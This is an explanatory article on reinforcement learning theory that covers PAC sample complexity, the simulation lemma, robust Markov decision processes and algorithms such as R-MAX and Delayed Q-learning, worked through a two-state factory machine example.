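# Sample complexity and robust Markov decision processes: what the guarantees say about a learned policy in new situations

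## What are a Markov decision process, a policy and a sample?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. The program, called the agent, takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and acts again. Engineers have used the method to play games, control robots and vehicles, and fine-tune large language models.

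Part of the theory of reinforcement learning is about how much data an agent needs. A typical theorem gives a number of samples after which the agent's way of acting is, with high probability, nearly as good as the best possible. The theorem concerns the training environment, which supplied the samples. People usually want to use the trained agent elsewhere or later, in a test environment that may differ from the training environment. Researchers who work on a second body of theory, on robust Markov decision processes, include some of these differences in the problem from the start. Both bodies of theory use the same mathematical description of an environment.

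### States, actions and rewards

That description is called a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes that came out of operations research in the 1950s. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the version that much of the theory uses. It has a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a finite set of actions. Each pair of a state s and an action a has transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chances of each possible next state s′, and a reward r(s, a), which by convention lies between 0 and 1. Rewards are multiplied by a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, for every step the agent has to wait for them.

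"Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. Someone modeling a car, for example, has to include its speed in the state as well as its position, because where the car goes next depends on both.

Consider a factory machine that is either Working or Broken. At each step the agent chooses between two settings, Fast and Careful. A Broken machine earns nothing, and nobody can repair it. The discount factor is 0.9. In the training environment neither setting ever breaks the machine:

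| State | Setting | Reward | Next state in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Fast | 1 | Working |
| Working | Careful | 0.8 | Working |
| Broken | Fast or Careful | 0 | Broken |

### Policies and their value

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action if the agent randomises. The two simplest policies for the machine are to run it on Fast forever and to run it on Careful forever. To compare them one needs their value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from a given starting state, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. Starting from Working, the value of always choosing Fast is

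1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10,

and the value of always choosing Careful is 0.8 × 10 = 8. From Broken, every policy has value 0.

Since no reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ). This quantity is also used as a horizon, a measure of how many steps matter. With γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10, and a reward about seven steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100, and a reward's weight halves after about 69 steps. Some theorists drop the discount factor and end the task after a fixed number of steps, H. If the machine runs for H = 10 steps, the two totals are again 10 and 8.

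In this fixed-length version, Chen and colleagues also let the transition probabilities vary from step to step within an episode, which is one run of H steps. The probabilities vary in the same way in every episode, so the environment itself does not change.

Infinite sums are awkward to work with. The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids them by splitting off the first reward. What remains is the value of the next state, discounted once. For a policy π that chooses action π(s) in state s,

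V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. For the machine on Fast this becomes V = 1 + 0.9V, and the solution is 10, as before. The best achievable value, V⋆, satisfies a similar equation in which the agent takes the better action at every state:

V⋆(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ].

From Working, choosing Fast yields 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while choosing Careful once and Fast from then on yields 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. Fast is therefore the optimal setting in training, and each Careful step lowers the value. For a task of H steps, the equation has no γ, and one solves it backwards from the end, where the remaining value is 0.

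A computer that has the transition probabilities can solve the discounted equation by starting from a guess, putting it into the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. From a first guess of 0, the estimated value of a Working machine rises to 1, 1.9 and then 2.71, and comes within 0.1 of the correct value, 10, after 44 rounds. This is called planning, and it uses no data. The transition probabilities appear in both equations, so if they change, the value of an unchanged policy can change, and a different policy may become the best one.

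### Where samples come from

A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to rely on samples. It may know the rewards. Chen and colleagues assume that it does, and note that one can relax this assumption without much effect. A sample is one observed step, consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. In the model-based approach, the agent takes N samples of the same state s and action a, estimates P(s′ | s, a) as the fraction that ended in s′, and then plans as if the estimate were correct. Model-free methods learn the values or the policy directly, without storing estimated probabilities.

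How the agent gets its samples matters a great deal. A generative model gives the agent the freest access, because it is a simulator that can be queried about any state and any action. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines it so that each query returns one independent draw of the next state. The agent can find out what a Broken machine does on Fast without first breaking one. The machine has four combinations of state and setting, so 100 samples of each make 400 in all. Few real environments permit this, though simulators for driving, robotics and games come close. Theorists like generative models because they remove the problem of exploration and leave only estimation.

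Interaction is more restrictive because the agent starts wherever the environment puts it and sees only the consequences of its own actions. In the protocol Chen and colleagues describe, the agent picks a policy, runs it for one episode of H steps, and uses everything it has seen so far to pick the next policy. K episodes give KH samples. The agent does not know beforehand which states it can reach or how to reach them, so it must use some steps to explore, which may reduce its reward. On the training machine, it will never see the Broken state, however long it runs.

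Sometimes the agent cannot act while it learns. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines this setting as learning from previously collected data without collecting more. The fixed dataset might be a year of factory logs or hospital records. Learning then depends heavily on coverage, which is how well the data represent the states and actions that the learned policy will meet. If last year's operators used only Careful, a million rows of logs contain no information about Fast. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, treats coverage as one of three factors in nearly every bound on the number of samples, along with the complexity of the environment and the kind of result the learner must deliver. Steier offers this as a reading aid, not a theorem, but it helps explain why the same number of samples can be ample in one setting and useless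 in another.

### Probably approximately correct

Because samples are random, a learner can draw the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose that on a riskier machine Careful is safe, but each Fast step has a 5 percent chance of causing a breakdown, which is enough to make Careful the better setting. Twenty queries about Fast will still show no breakdowns about 36 percent of the time, and a learner with those samples would wrongly choose Fast. With 59 queries, the chance of seeing no breakdowns falls just below 5 percent, but no number of queries brings it to zero.

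Theorists therefore settle for a policy that is probably approximately correct, or PAC. "Approximately" allows a shortfall ε: from every starting state s, the learned policy π must satisfy

V^π(s) ≥ V⋆(s) − ε.

"Probably" means that the inequality must hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the random samples, where δ is the allowed failure probability. The sample complexity is the number of samples after which this guarantee holds, and it grows as ε and δ shrink. On the training machine, the value of always choosing Careful is 2 below the best value, so this policy satisfies the inequality when ε = 2 but not when ε = 1. Every policy satisfies it when ε = 10, so the guarantee would be trivial. Both values in the inequality are for the training environment.

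Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, trace the term to Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of supervised learning, in which a learner studies labelled examples and must then label new ones from the same source with few errors. PAC-MDP, their version for agents that learn while they act, counts the steps on which the agent still behaves badly.

### Four meanings of "new situation"

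Whether a learned policy will work in a new situation depends on what is new about it.

The agent may reach a state that it has not visited before, in an environment that has not changed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that "generalisation" in reinforcement learning historically referred to this case. The problem is a lack of data, which *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from a change in the environment. A policy can lead the agent into states that its dataset barely covers, and fail there, even though the transition probabilities have not changed.

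The reward can also change while the world stays the same. Suppose customers begin to pay for quality, so that Careful earns 1 a step and Fast only 0.8. What the agent has learned about breakdowns remains true, but its policy is now the wrong one. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) classifies this as task generalisation and separates it from dynamics generalisation, which concerns changed transition probabilities.

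Suppose the factory moves the machine to a hotter hall, where each Fast step breaks it with probability 0.1. The old samples still accurately describe how the machine behaved before the move, but not how it behaves now. A common measure of the size of such a change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all next states, of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. For Fast, the probabilities of Working and Broken were 1 and 0 and are now 0.9 and 0.1, so the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. Chen and colleagues use an equivalent definition, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. Here a breakdown has the largest gap, 0.1. A robust Markov decision process guards against such changes by using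 a set of possible transition probabilities. In the hot hall, the agent can also reach Broken, a state that it could never have reached by interaction in training. Support shift occurs when the agent reaches states in the test environment that it never or almost never reaches in the training environment.

The test environment may also be a new member of a family. A factory may own hundreds of machines, each with its own chance of breaking down, and the agent may train on some of them and then run another. Kirk and colleagues describe such families as contextual Markov decision processes. A context stays fixed during an episode and determines everything about the environment except the available actions. In medicine, the context might be the patient. In Procgen, a benchmark of computer-generated video games, the context is the random seed that produces a level. The standard test is to train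 on 200 levels drawn at random from the full range and then play levels from that full range. Training and test levels therefore share a source, much as in Valiant's model. They do not when a robot trains in simulation and then works in a real building.

These four meanings don't cover every change. Wibowo and colleagues also list changes in where episodes start, what the agent can observe of the state, and how accurately the equipment carries out the chosen action. The ranking of methods varied with the component that had changed, and no method did best throughout, both in the published benchmarks they examined and in their own small gridworld experiments with three standard algorithms. They ask anyone who claims a method is robust to name the changes they tested it under.

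## How much worse can a policy do when its environment changes?

Suppose an agent has finished learning and its policy stays fixed. Its owner then uses it in a test environment with the same states, actions and rewards as the training environment, but with slightly different transition probabilities. A result that theorists call the simulation lemma limits how far the policy's value can move. Let β be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the next-state distributions of the two environments. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every policy π and every starting state s,

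|V^π(s) in training − V^π(s) in test| ≤ γβ/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 90β. The bound limits how much a policy's value can rise or fall when the environment changes.

### Where the two horizon factors come from

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard proof, which begins with the Bellman equation. Write P and V for the transition probabilities and the policy's value in training, and Q and W for the same quantities in test. Let a be the action that the policy takes in state s. The rewards are equal, so they cancel when one Bellman equation is subtracted from the other:

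V(s) − W(s) = γ [ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Σ Q(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ].

The two sums differ both in their probabilities and in their values. Adding and subtracting Σ Q(s′ | s, a) V(s′) separates these differences:

V(s) − W(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − Q(s′ | s, a)] V(s′) + γ Σ Q(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − W(s′)].

The first sum is the effect of one changed transition. Changing P to Q moves at most β of the probability from some next states to others. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so in the worst case probability β moves from a state with value 1/(1 − γ) to one with value 0, and the sum is at most β/(1 − γ). The first horizon factor, 1/(1 − γ), appears here because a single bad transition can make the agent lose all its later reward.

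For the second sum, let D be the largest gap between V and W at any state. An average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap, so this sum is at most D. The inequality holds at every state, including the one with the largest gap, which gives

D ≤ γβ/(1 − γ) + γD.

Subtracting γD from both sides gives (1 − γ)D ≤ γβ/(1 − γ), and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma. This division adds the second horizon factor, 1/(1 − γ), because the changed environment can affect the transition at any step within the effective horizon, not just the first.

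Constants vary between papers because many authors measure the change by the sum of absolute differences, which is 2β. The textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses this sum without halving it, so its bound is twice as large as the one above.

### Changed rewards and tasks of fixed length

If the expected rewards also differ, by at most α for each state and action, then the right-hand side of the inequality for D increases by α, and the final bound increases by α/(1 − γ). This term has only one horizon factor because a changed reward affects the total on the step where the agent receives it, but does not change which state the agent goes to next. With γ = 0.99, changing every reward by 0.01 can change a policy's value by at most 1. For a change of 0.01 in the transition probabilities, the lemma's bound is 99 out of a possible 100.

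For episodes of H steps, the form of the bound depends on how one scales the rewards. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, assume that the rewards of a whole episode add up to at most 1. The value of a policy then changes by at most

αH + βH.

The second term accounts for the chance that the change in the environment sends the agent somewhere else. This chance is at most β at each step and at most βH over H steps, and an agent sent off course can lose at most the whole episode's reward, which is 1. If each step can instead give a reward of up to 1, an episode can give up to H, and Lobel and Parr's version of the bound is αH + βH(H − 1)/2. This bound again grows with the square of the horizon because the agent has more reward to lose.

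Malik and colleagues point out that transfer is automatic when α and β are both much smaller than 1/H, because a nearly optimal policy for one environment is then nearly optimal for the others. In an episode of 100 steps with unchanged rewards, β = 0.0001 limits the change to 1 percent of the largest possible total reward. With β = 0.01, the limit is the entire total, so the lemma doesn't rule out any change. Malik and colleagues also prove that differences of this size can make it exponentially hard to find one policy that works across many environments, which a later section discusses.

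### The machine in the hotter hall

The factory machine example shows how tight the bound is. If each Fast step breaks the machine with probability p, the Bellman equation becomes V = 1 + 0.9(1 − p)V, which gives V = 1/(0.1 + 0.9p). The total variation distance between the old and new distributions for Fast is p.

| Chance that a Fast step breaks the machine | Value of always choosing Fast | Actual fall | Fall the lemma allows |
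|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 9.17 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 8.18 | 45 |

The bound is nearly exact at 0.01 and almost double the actual drop at 0.1. At 0.5 it is uninformative because it exceeds 10, the largest possible drop.

The reason is that the machine can break only once. A breakdown loses future reward worth 10, discounted by one step, so each Fast step on a working machine has an expected loss of 0.9 × p × 10 = 9p. The lemma multiplies this loss by the full horizon of 10, as if the machine were still working at every step. That is almost true when p = 0.01, because the machine works for 9.17 discounted steps, and the fall is 0.09 × 9.17 = 0.83. When p = 0.1, the expected loss per step is 0.9, but the machine works for only 5.26 discounted steps, so the fall is 4.74 instead of 9.

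Lobel and Parr trace the looseness to the recursive step in the proof, which in effect lets a further β of the probability go astray at every step, even after more than all of it has done so. They track the overlap between the two environments instead, meaning the share of probability that both assign to the same states. At least (1 − β)^t of it remains after t steps. With β = 0.1, adding up the drift step by step gives a total variation distance of 2 after 20 steps, which is impossible, while the overlap argument gives at most 0.88. For unchanged rewards, their improved bound is

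1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − β)).

For the machine, this equals the actual fall in every row of the table, because the machine has the same form as the pair of environments Lobel and Parr use to prove that their bound can't be improved. That form has one state with reward 1, one with reward 0, and a small chance of moving permanently from the first to the second. The older bound is the straight-line approximation to theirs when β is small.

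In their formula, a breakdown chance of β has the same effect on the value as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − β), so β is small only if it is small compared with 1 − γ. A 1 percent chance of a breakdown cuts the value of Fast by only 8 percent when γ = 0.9, but from 100 to about 50 when γ = 0.99. The policy actually loses this value, so a better proof cannot remove the sensitivity.

### Only the states a policy visits count

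The lemma uses the largest change anywhere in the environment, so it can be far too pessimistic for a particular policy. Suppose a Broken machine restarts by itself in the test environment, and nothing else changes. The distance at Broken is 1, so the lemma allows a change in value of 90. But a machine that starts out Working never breaks, so its value does not change. Similarly, if Careful remains safe in the hot hall, always choosing Careful is still worth 8, however often Fast breaks the machine.

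An exact version of the lemma takes this into account. Instead of replacing the second sum in the proof by its largest possible value, one can substitute the equation into itself again and again. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) follows this route, which turns the difference in value into a discounted sum of one-step errors along the policy's own path. In the notation used above,

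V(s₀) − W(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − Q(s′ | s, a)] V(s′),

where the average runs over states and actions in proportion to the discounted time that the policy spends on them in the test environment. A state that the policy never reaches there has weight zero.

Using this formula requires knowing which states the policy visits in the test environment, and it may not be possible to learn that from training data. Swapping the two environments in the formula weights the errors by visits in training instead, but the formula then contains the test values, which are just as unknown.

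The identity also explains why a policy learned in an inaccurate model can still be the right one. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) applies the identity to two policies and subtracts one result from the other. The error in the predicted difference between their values depends only on the difference between their average errors. Suppose the hot hall makes both settings break the machine with probability 0.1. Fast's value then falls from 10 to 5.26 and Careful's from 8 to 4.21. Both values are nearly 50% lower than the training environment predicts, but Fast is still the better policy.

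### From a change in value to a shortfall

A PAC guarantee limits how far a learned policy falls short of the best policy, but the best policy may change with the environment. Suppose the value of any single policy changes by at most B between training and test. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in training then falls short of the test optimum by at most 2B. The best test policy may be worth up to B less in training than in the test environment, and the training-optimal policy may lose up to B when it moves to the test environment.

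The same argument works for a policy that is only within ε of optimal in training. Its shortfall in test is at most ε + 2B, with the same probability of at least 1 − δ. A PAC guarantee therefore carries over to a changed environment, but in a weaker form and only if a limit on the change is known.

This limit is often far larger than the actual shortfall. As long as Fast breaks the machine less than about 2.8 percent of the time and Careful is safe, Fast is still the better setting, so the learned policy has no shortfall even though its value has dropped. If Fast breaks the machine 10 percent of the time, Careful is better, and the shortfall of always choosing Fast is 8 − 5.26 = 2.74. The simulation lemma gives B = 9 in this case, so the limit is 18.

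### Estimation error and environment change

Kearns and Singh (2002) first proved the lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, for an agent that plans in a model estimated from its own experience, rather than for a changed environment. They wanted to know how accurate the model must be for a policy's value in the model to be within ε of its true value. Their version requires each individual transition probability to be accurate to within an amount proportional to (ε/(NTG))², where N is the number of states, T the number of steps that matter and G the largest possible return. Going from 2 states to 1,000 makes this tolerance 250,000 times smaller.

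*Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (Kakade, Kearns and Langford, 2003) deals with environments that have very many or infinitely many states, where such a requirement is impractical. It compares whole next-state distributions instead. If, for each state and action, the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities add up to at most α, then the differences between the probabilities of entire T-step paths add up to at most αT. If rewards are also accurate to within α, the average reward per step changes by at most α(T + 1), regardless of the number of states. Later work on learning guarantees uses this form of the bound. Strehl and colleagues, for example, use it to decide how often their agent must try each action.

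The same mathematics applies when neither environment is an estimate. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) similarly compares a simulator with the real system it imitates. The two start with the same distribution over states, and their distributions move apart by at most β per step. If the reward per step is at most 1, the difference in value is at most the sum of γ^t × tβ over all steps t, which is again γβ/(1 − γ)².

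In practice both comparisons matter at once, because the agent plans in a model estimated from training samples and the policy is then used in the test environment. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the estimated model to the test environment is at most the estimation error plus the environment change. Only the estimation error depends on the number of training samples, and a bound that Strehl and colleagues use shows how fast it shrinks as that number grows. The table applies this bound to an environment with two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and 95 percent confidence that the bound holds for all four state-action pairs at once.

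| Samples of each state and action | Estimation error (total variation distance) | Error in value the lemma allows | Distance from training to the hot hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 14.3 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 1.43 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

These figures hold for any environment of this size. On the training machine, where nothing is random, one sample of each combination gives the exact probabilities. The agent then has an exact model of the training environment, but Fast still loses 4.74 of its value in the hot hall.

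The table also shows why long horizons need so much data. A hundred times as many samples reduce the estimation error only tenfold. An error in value of ε requires an estimation error of about (1 − γ)²ε, so the number of samples needed grows with 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). Agarwal and colleagues first derive this rate and then improve on it, because an agent can find a nearly optimal policy without an accurate model of the whole environment. Such improvements reduce the number of samples needed from the training environment, but the agent would need data from the hot hall to reduce the values in the last column.

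## What does a PAC-MDP algorithm promise, and how many samples does it take?

A PAC-MDP algorithm limits the number of steps on which an agent does badly while it learns. Strehl and colleagues count these steps with a definition from Sham Kakade's 2003 doctoral thesis. Suppose that at step t the agent is in state s_t. Let A_t stand for everything the algorithm will do from then on, including how it will react to what it has yet to learn. Kakade's sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps t on which

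V^(A_t)(s_t) < V⋆(s_t) − ε.

The left side is the reward the algorithm can expect from its current state, and V⋆(s_t) is the value of the best policy from that same state. (An agent that has already ruined its prospects is therefore compared only with the best it can still do, which the next section takes up.)

An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for every ε and δ, the number of steps on which its policy is more than ε worse than optimal stays below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. An efficient PAC-MDP algorithm also keeps its memory and its computation per step below a polynomial in the same quantities.

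Many simple learners fail this test. One example is an agent that explores a corridor of 30 states by choosing actions at random. One action moves the agent forward, the other returns it to the start, and only the far end gives a reward. The agent needs about a billion steps on average to reach the end, and each extra state doubles the time.

The definition also differs from Valiant's model, in which the learner makes all its mistakes during a training phase and then outputs its answer. A PAC-MDP agent never has to signal that it has finished learning, and its bad steps can come at any time.

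### From E3 to R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning

In 1994 Claude-Nicolas Fiechter proved the first polynomial guarantee of this kind, for an agent that can return to a fixed start state at any time. Kearns and Singh removed the need for resets with E3, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit. E3 keeps track of the states in which the agent has tried every action often enough. From such a state it computes one plan for collecting reward and another for reaching less familiar states, and chooses between them.

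R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2001, needs only one plan. It assigns the highest possible value to anything the agent has not tried enough, so maximizing value also leads the agent to explore. The early analyses of E3 and R-MAX depended on a mixing time, roughly the time a policy takes to settle into its long-run behavior. According to the online timeline *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, Kakade's thesis removed that dependence. In 2006 Strehl, Li, Littman and two colleagues introduced Delayed Q-learning, the first model-free algorithm with a PAC-MDP proof.

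### R-MAX step by step

R-MAX has one main setting, a visit threshold m. In the version Strehl and colleagues analyze, with no prior information about the values, it works as follows:

1. Give every state-action pair the value 1/(1 − γ), the largest total reward possible.
2. In the current state, take the action with the highest value, and record the reward and the next state.
3. When the agent has tried a pair m times, mark the pair as known. Estimate its reward and transition probabilities from those m tries, and solve the Bellman equations again. Known pairs use the estimates, and all other pairs keep the value 1/(1 − γ).
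4. Go back to step 2, and ignore any further samples of known pairs.

On the factory machine with γ = 0.9, all values start at 10. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by trying Careful. After m tries, the value of Careful drops to 9.8, so the agent switches to Fast. After m tries of Fast, its value is still 10, so the agent stays with it.

When j tries of Careful remain, the algorithm's shortfall is 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(j−1)) = 2(1 − 0.9^j). For ε = 1, the shortfall exceeds ε when j is 7 or more, so the agent makes m − 6 mistakes. The last six tries of Careful aren't mistakes, because the switch to Fast comes soon enough to keep the shortfall below 1. For ε = 2, the agent makes no mistakes, because the shortfall is always below 2.

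The machine never breaks in this training run, so the agent's table still gives a Broken machine the value 10, although its true value is 0. This error does no harm in training but could matter in a new situation where machines break. R-MAX also stops learning about a pair after m tries. If the factory then moved its machines to the hotter hall, the agent would keep choosing Fast no matter how many machines it broke.

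### Why the mistakes run out

To prove that R-MAX is PAC-MDP, Strehl and colleagues introduce an imaginary environment, here called the hybrid. In the hybrid, known state-action pairs have their true transition probabilities, and an unknown pair leads to a state where the agent stays forever and collects the maximum reward. The agent's own model is the same, except that it uses estimated probabilities for the known pairs.

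The model has to be accurate. If m is large enough, the simulation lemma guarantees that every policy's value in the agent's model is within ε of its value in the hybrid.

The model is also optimistic. The hybrid is the training environment except that unknown pairs give the maximum reward, so its best value is at least V⋆. The agent's computed value V_t is therefore at least V⋆ − ε in every state.

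Now consider the next T steps, where T = ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ). This is long enough that all later reward is worth at most ε. Let p be the probability that the agent tries an unknown pair during those steps. Until it does, the training environment and the hybrid behave identically, so the difference between them costs the agent at most 2p/(1 − γ). Putting the pieces together,

value of the algorithm in training
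≥ value of its current policy in the hybrid − ε − 2p/(1 − γ)
≥ V_t − 2ε − 2p/(1 − γ)
≥ V⋆ − 3ε − 2p/(1 − γ).

If p is below ε(1 − γ)/2, the last term is less than ε and the agent is within 4ε of optimal. (Running the proof with ε/4 in place of ε reduces this to ε.) If p is larger, the agent has a real chance of soon trying an unknown pair and learning from it. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, for example, that chance is at least 5 percent within about 23 steps.

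It cannot go on learning forever. Each pair is unknown for only m tries, so the agent can try unknown pairs at most mSA times in total. If each stretch of T steps has at least a chance ε(1 − γ)/2 of using up one of these tries, they will very probably all be gone after about mSA × T × 2/(ε(1 − γ)) bad steps. The required m grows with S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴). Multiplying everything out, and leaving aside constants and logarithms, gives at most

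S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

steps on which R-MAX is more than ε below optimal.

The agent's samples are not independent, because what it sees affects where it goes next and so which state-action pairs it tries again. Strehl and colleagues use the Markov property to deal with this. Every time the agent tries a given pair, the next state is a fresh draw from the same probabilities, whatever happened before, so the usual concentration inequalities still apply. This step of the proof requires an unchanging environment. If the probabilities drift during the m tries, the estimate is an average over several environments and may be accurate for none of them.

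### A count for ten states

Consider an environment with 10 states, 4 actions, known rewards, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. Suppose the estimated model must give every policy's value to within 1, on a scale from 0 to 10. By the simulation lemma, this holds if the total variation distance between the estimated and true next-state distributions is at most 1/90 for every state-action pair, which means the absolute differences in probability for each pair add up to at most 0.0222.

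A concentration lemma that Strehl and colleagues use gives the number of samples. After m samples of a pair, these differences add up to at most

√( 2[ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ′)] / m )

with probability at least 1 − δ′. The estimates for all 40 pairs have to be good at once, so δ′ = 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The bracket is then 6.93 + 6.68 = 13.61, and m comes to about 55,100. For 40 pairs that makes 2.2 million samples.

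A policy that is optimal in this model may fall short of the true optimum by 2, which is twice the error in value. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 requires halving that error, which takes four times as much data, or 8.8 million samples.

These counts assume that the agent can sample every state-action pair at will, but an agent running R-MAX has to find its own way to each pair. With m = 55,100, the argument above allows about a billion bad steps, even when only steps more than 4 below optimal count as bad.

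The best known rate, SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), is far lower. For ε = 1, it comes to 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 before constants and logarithms. It has one fewer factor of S than the first count, where the extra S comes from the term ln(2^S − 2), and one fewer factor of the horizon.

### Saving a factor of S

Estimating a whole distribution over next states takes more samples as the number of states grows. But the Bellman equation uses that distribution only to compute the average value of the next state, which is a single number. Delayed Q-learning estimates this number directly.

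The algorithm stores one value per state-action pair, starting at 1/(1 − γ), and takes the action with the highest stored value. After m tries of a pair, it averages m targets, each consisting of the reward plus γ times the stored value of the state that followed. It replaces the pair's stored value with this average plus a small margin ε₁, but only if the average is at least 2ε₁ below the stored value. Every update therefore lowers a value by at least ε₁, and since values cannot fall below 0, each pair can have at most 1/(ε₁(1 − γ)) updates. Like the proof for R-MAX, the proof uses optimism, accuracy and a limit on the amount of learning, but here a pair counts as known when its stored value nearly satisfies the Bellman equation.

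Delayed Q-learning's bound is SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) bad steps. With ten times as many states, this bound grows tenfold, while R-MAX's grows a hundredfold. An environment has S²A transition probabilities, so the agent can act well long before it could have estimated them all. However, the bound depends more strongly on ε and 1 − γ than R-MAX's does, partly because Delayed Q-learning discards each batch of m samples after using it once.

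### Saving a factor of the horizon

The other saving comes from analysing randomness more carefully. In *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013) obtained it for agents with a generative model. In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) obtained it for agents that explore, and illustrated the idea with a two-state process much like the factory machine.

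Suppose an agent takes 10,000 samples of Fast to estimate p, the probability that it breaks the machine. The estimate is typically off by 0.005 if p is 0.5, but by only 0.001 if p is 0.01. The smaller error changes the estimated value of always choosing Fast by more, about 0.075 compared with 0.015, because that value, 1/(0.1 + 0.9p), is most sensitive to p when breakdowns are rare.

The older proofs multiply the largest sampling error by the greatest sensitivity, which gives 0.005 × 90 = 0.45, but no machine has both. The typical error in value is actually largest at a breakdown rate of about 3.5 percent, where it is just under 0.1. Newer proofs get this improvement by replacing Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the largest possible variance, with Bernstein's, which uses the actual variance.

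Something similar holds for environments of any size. The total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most 1/(1 − γ)². This variance satisfies a Bellman equation in which the variance of the next state's value replaces the reward, so the variances along a path add up to at most about 1/(1 − γ)². Assuming the worst case at each of 1/(1 − γ) steps would give a looser bound of 1/(1 − γ)³.

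Lattimore and Hutter needed an extra assumption to reach a bound of SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) for an exploring agent. They assumed that each state-action pair has at most two possible next states and that the algorithm knows which two. The factory machine meets this condition, but most environments don't. Replacing each transition with a tree of two-way branches makes any environment qualify, but multiplies the bound by another factor of S. They thought the assumption was probably unnecessary, but could not remove it from the proof without adding that factor.

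### Two machines that look alike

Theorists show that no algorithm can do much better by constructing environments that require different policies but produce almost the same data. For example, suppose the Careful setting is safe and worth 8 on two factory machines. The Fast setting causes a breakdown 2 percent of the time on machine A, where it is worth 8.47, and 4 percent of the time on machine B, where it is worth 7.35. No single policy, even one that mixes the two settings, is within ε = 0.2 of optimal on both machines. An algorithm with a PAC guarantee must therefore determine which machine it has.

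Only samples of Fast help to tell the machines apart, and each gives little evidence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence a sample gives on average for the true distribution over a rival one. For a 2 percent chance against a 4 percent chance, it is 0.0063. An algorithm that answers correctly with probability 95 percent on either machine needs total expected evidence of at least 2.65. On machine A, it therefore needs at least 2.65/0.0063, or about 418, samples of Fast on average. The same arithmetic applies if one machine is moved to a hotter hall that raises its breakdown rate from 2 to 4 percent. An agent that takes fresh samples there still needs hundreds of them to tell the halls apart this reliably.

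In the hardest cases the breakdown rate is close to 1 − γ. A difference of ε in value then means a difference of about ε(1 − γ)² in the breakdown rate, and each sample provides evidence of about ε²(1 − γ)³. So telling the two machines apart takes about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples, and an environment containing SA such problems takes SA times as many. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues build their hard environments from states like these, which usually lead back to themselves.

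For exploring agents, Strehl and colleagues had proved a lower bound of SA/ε², with no horizon factor, for a restricted class of algorithms. Lattimore and Hutter raised it to SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) for all algorithms. In their environment, every action in one state leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one action whose probability of reaching the good state is higher by 16ε(1 − γ). Finding that action takes about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) tries per action. The third horizon factor comes from a waiting state before the choice, where the agent spends about 1/(1 − γ) steps. It cannot make a wrong choice there, but Kakade's definition counts each of those steps as a mistake if the agent is going to choose badly afterwards.

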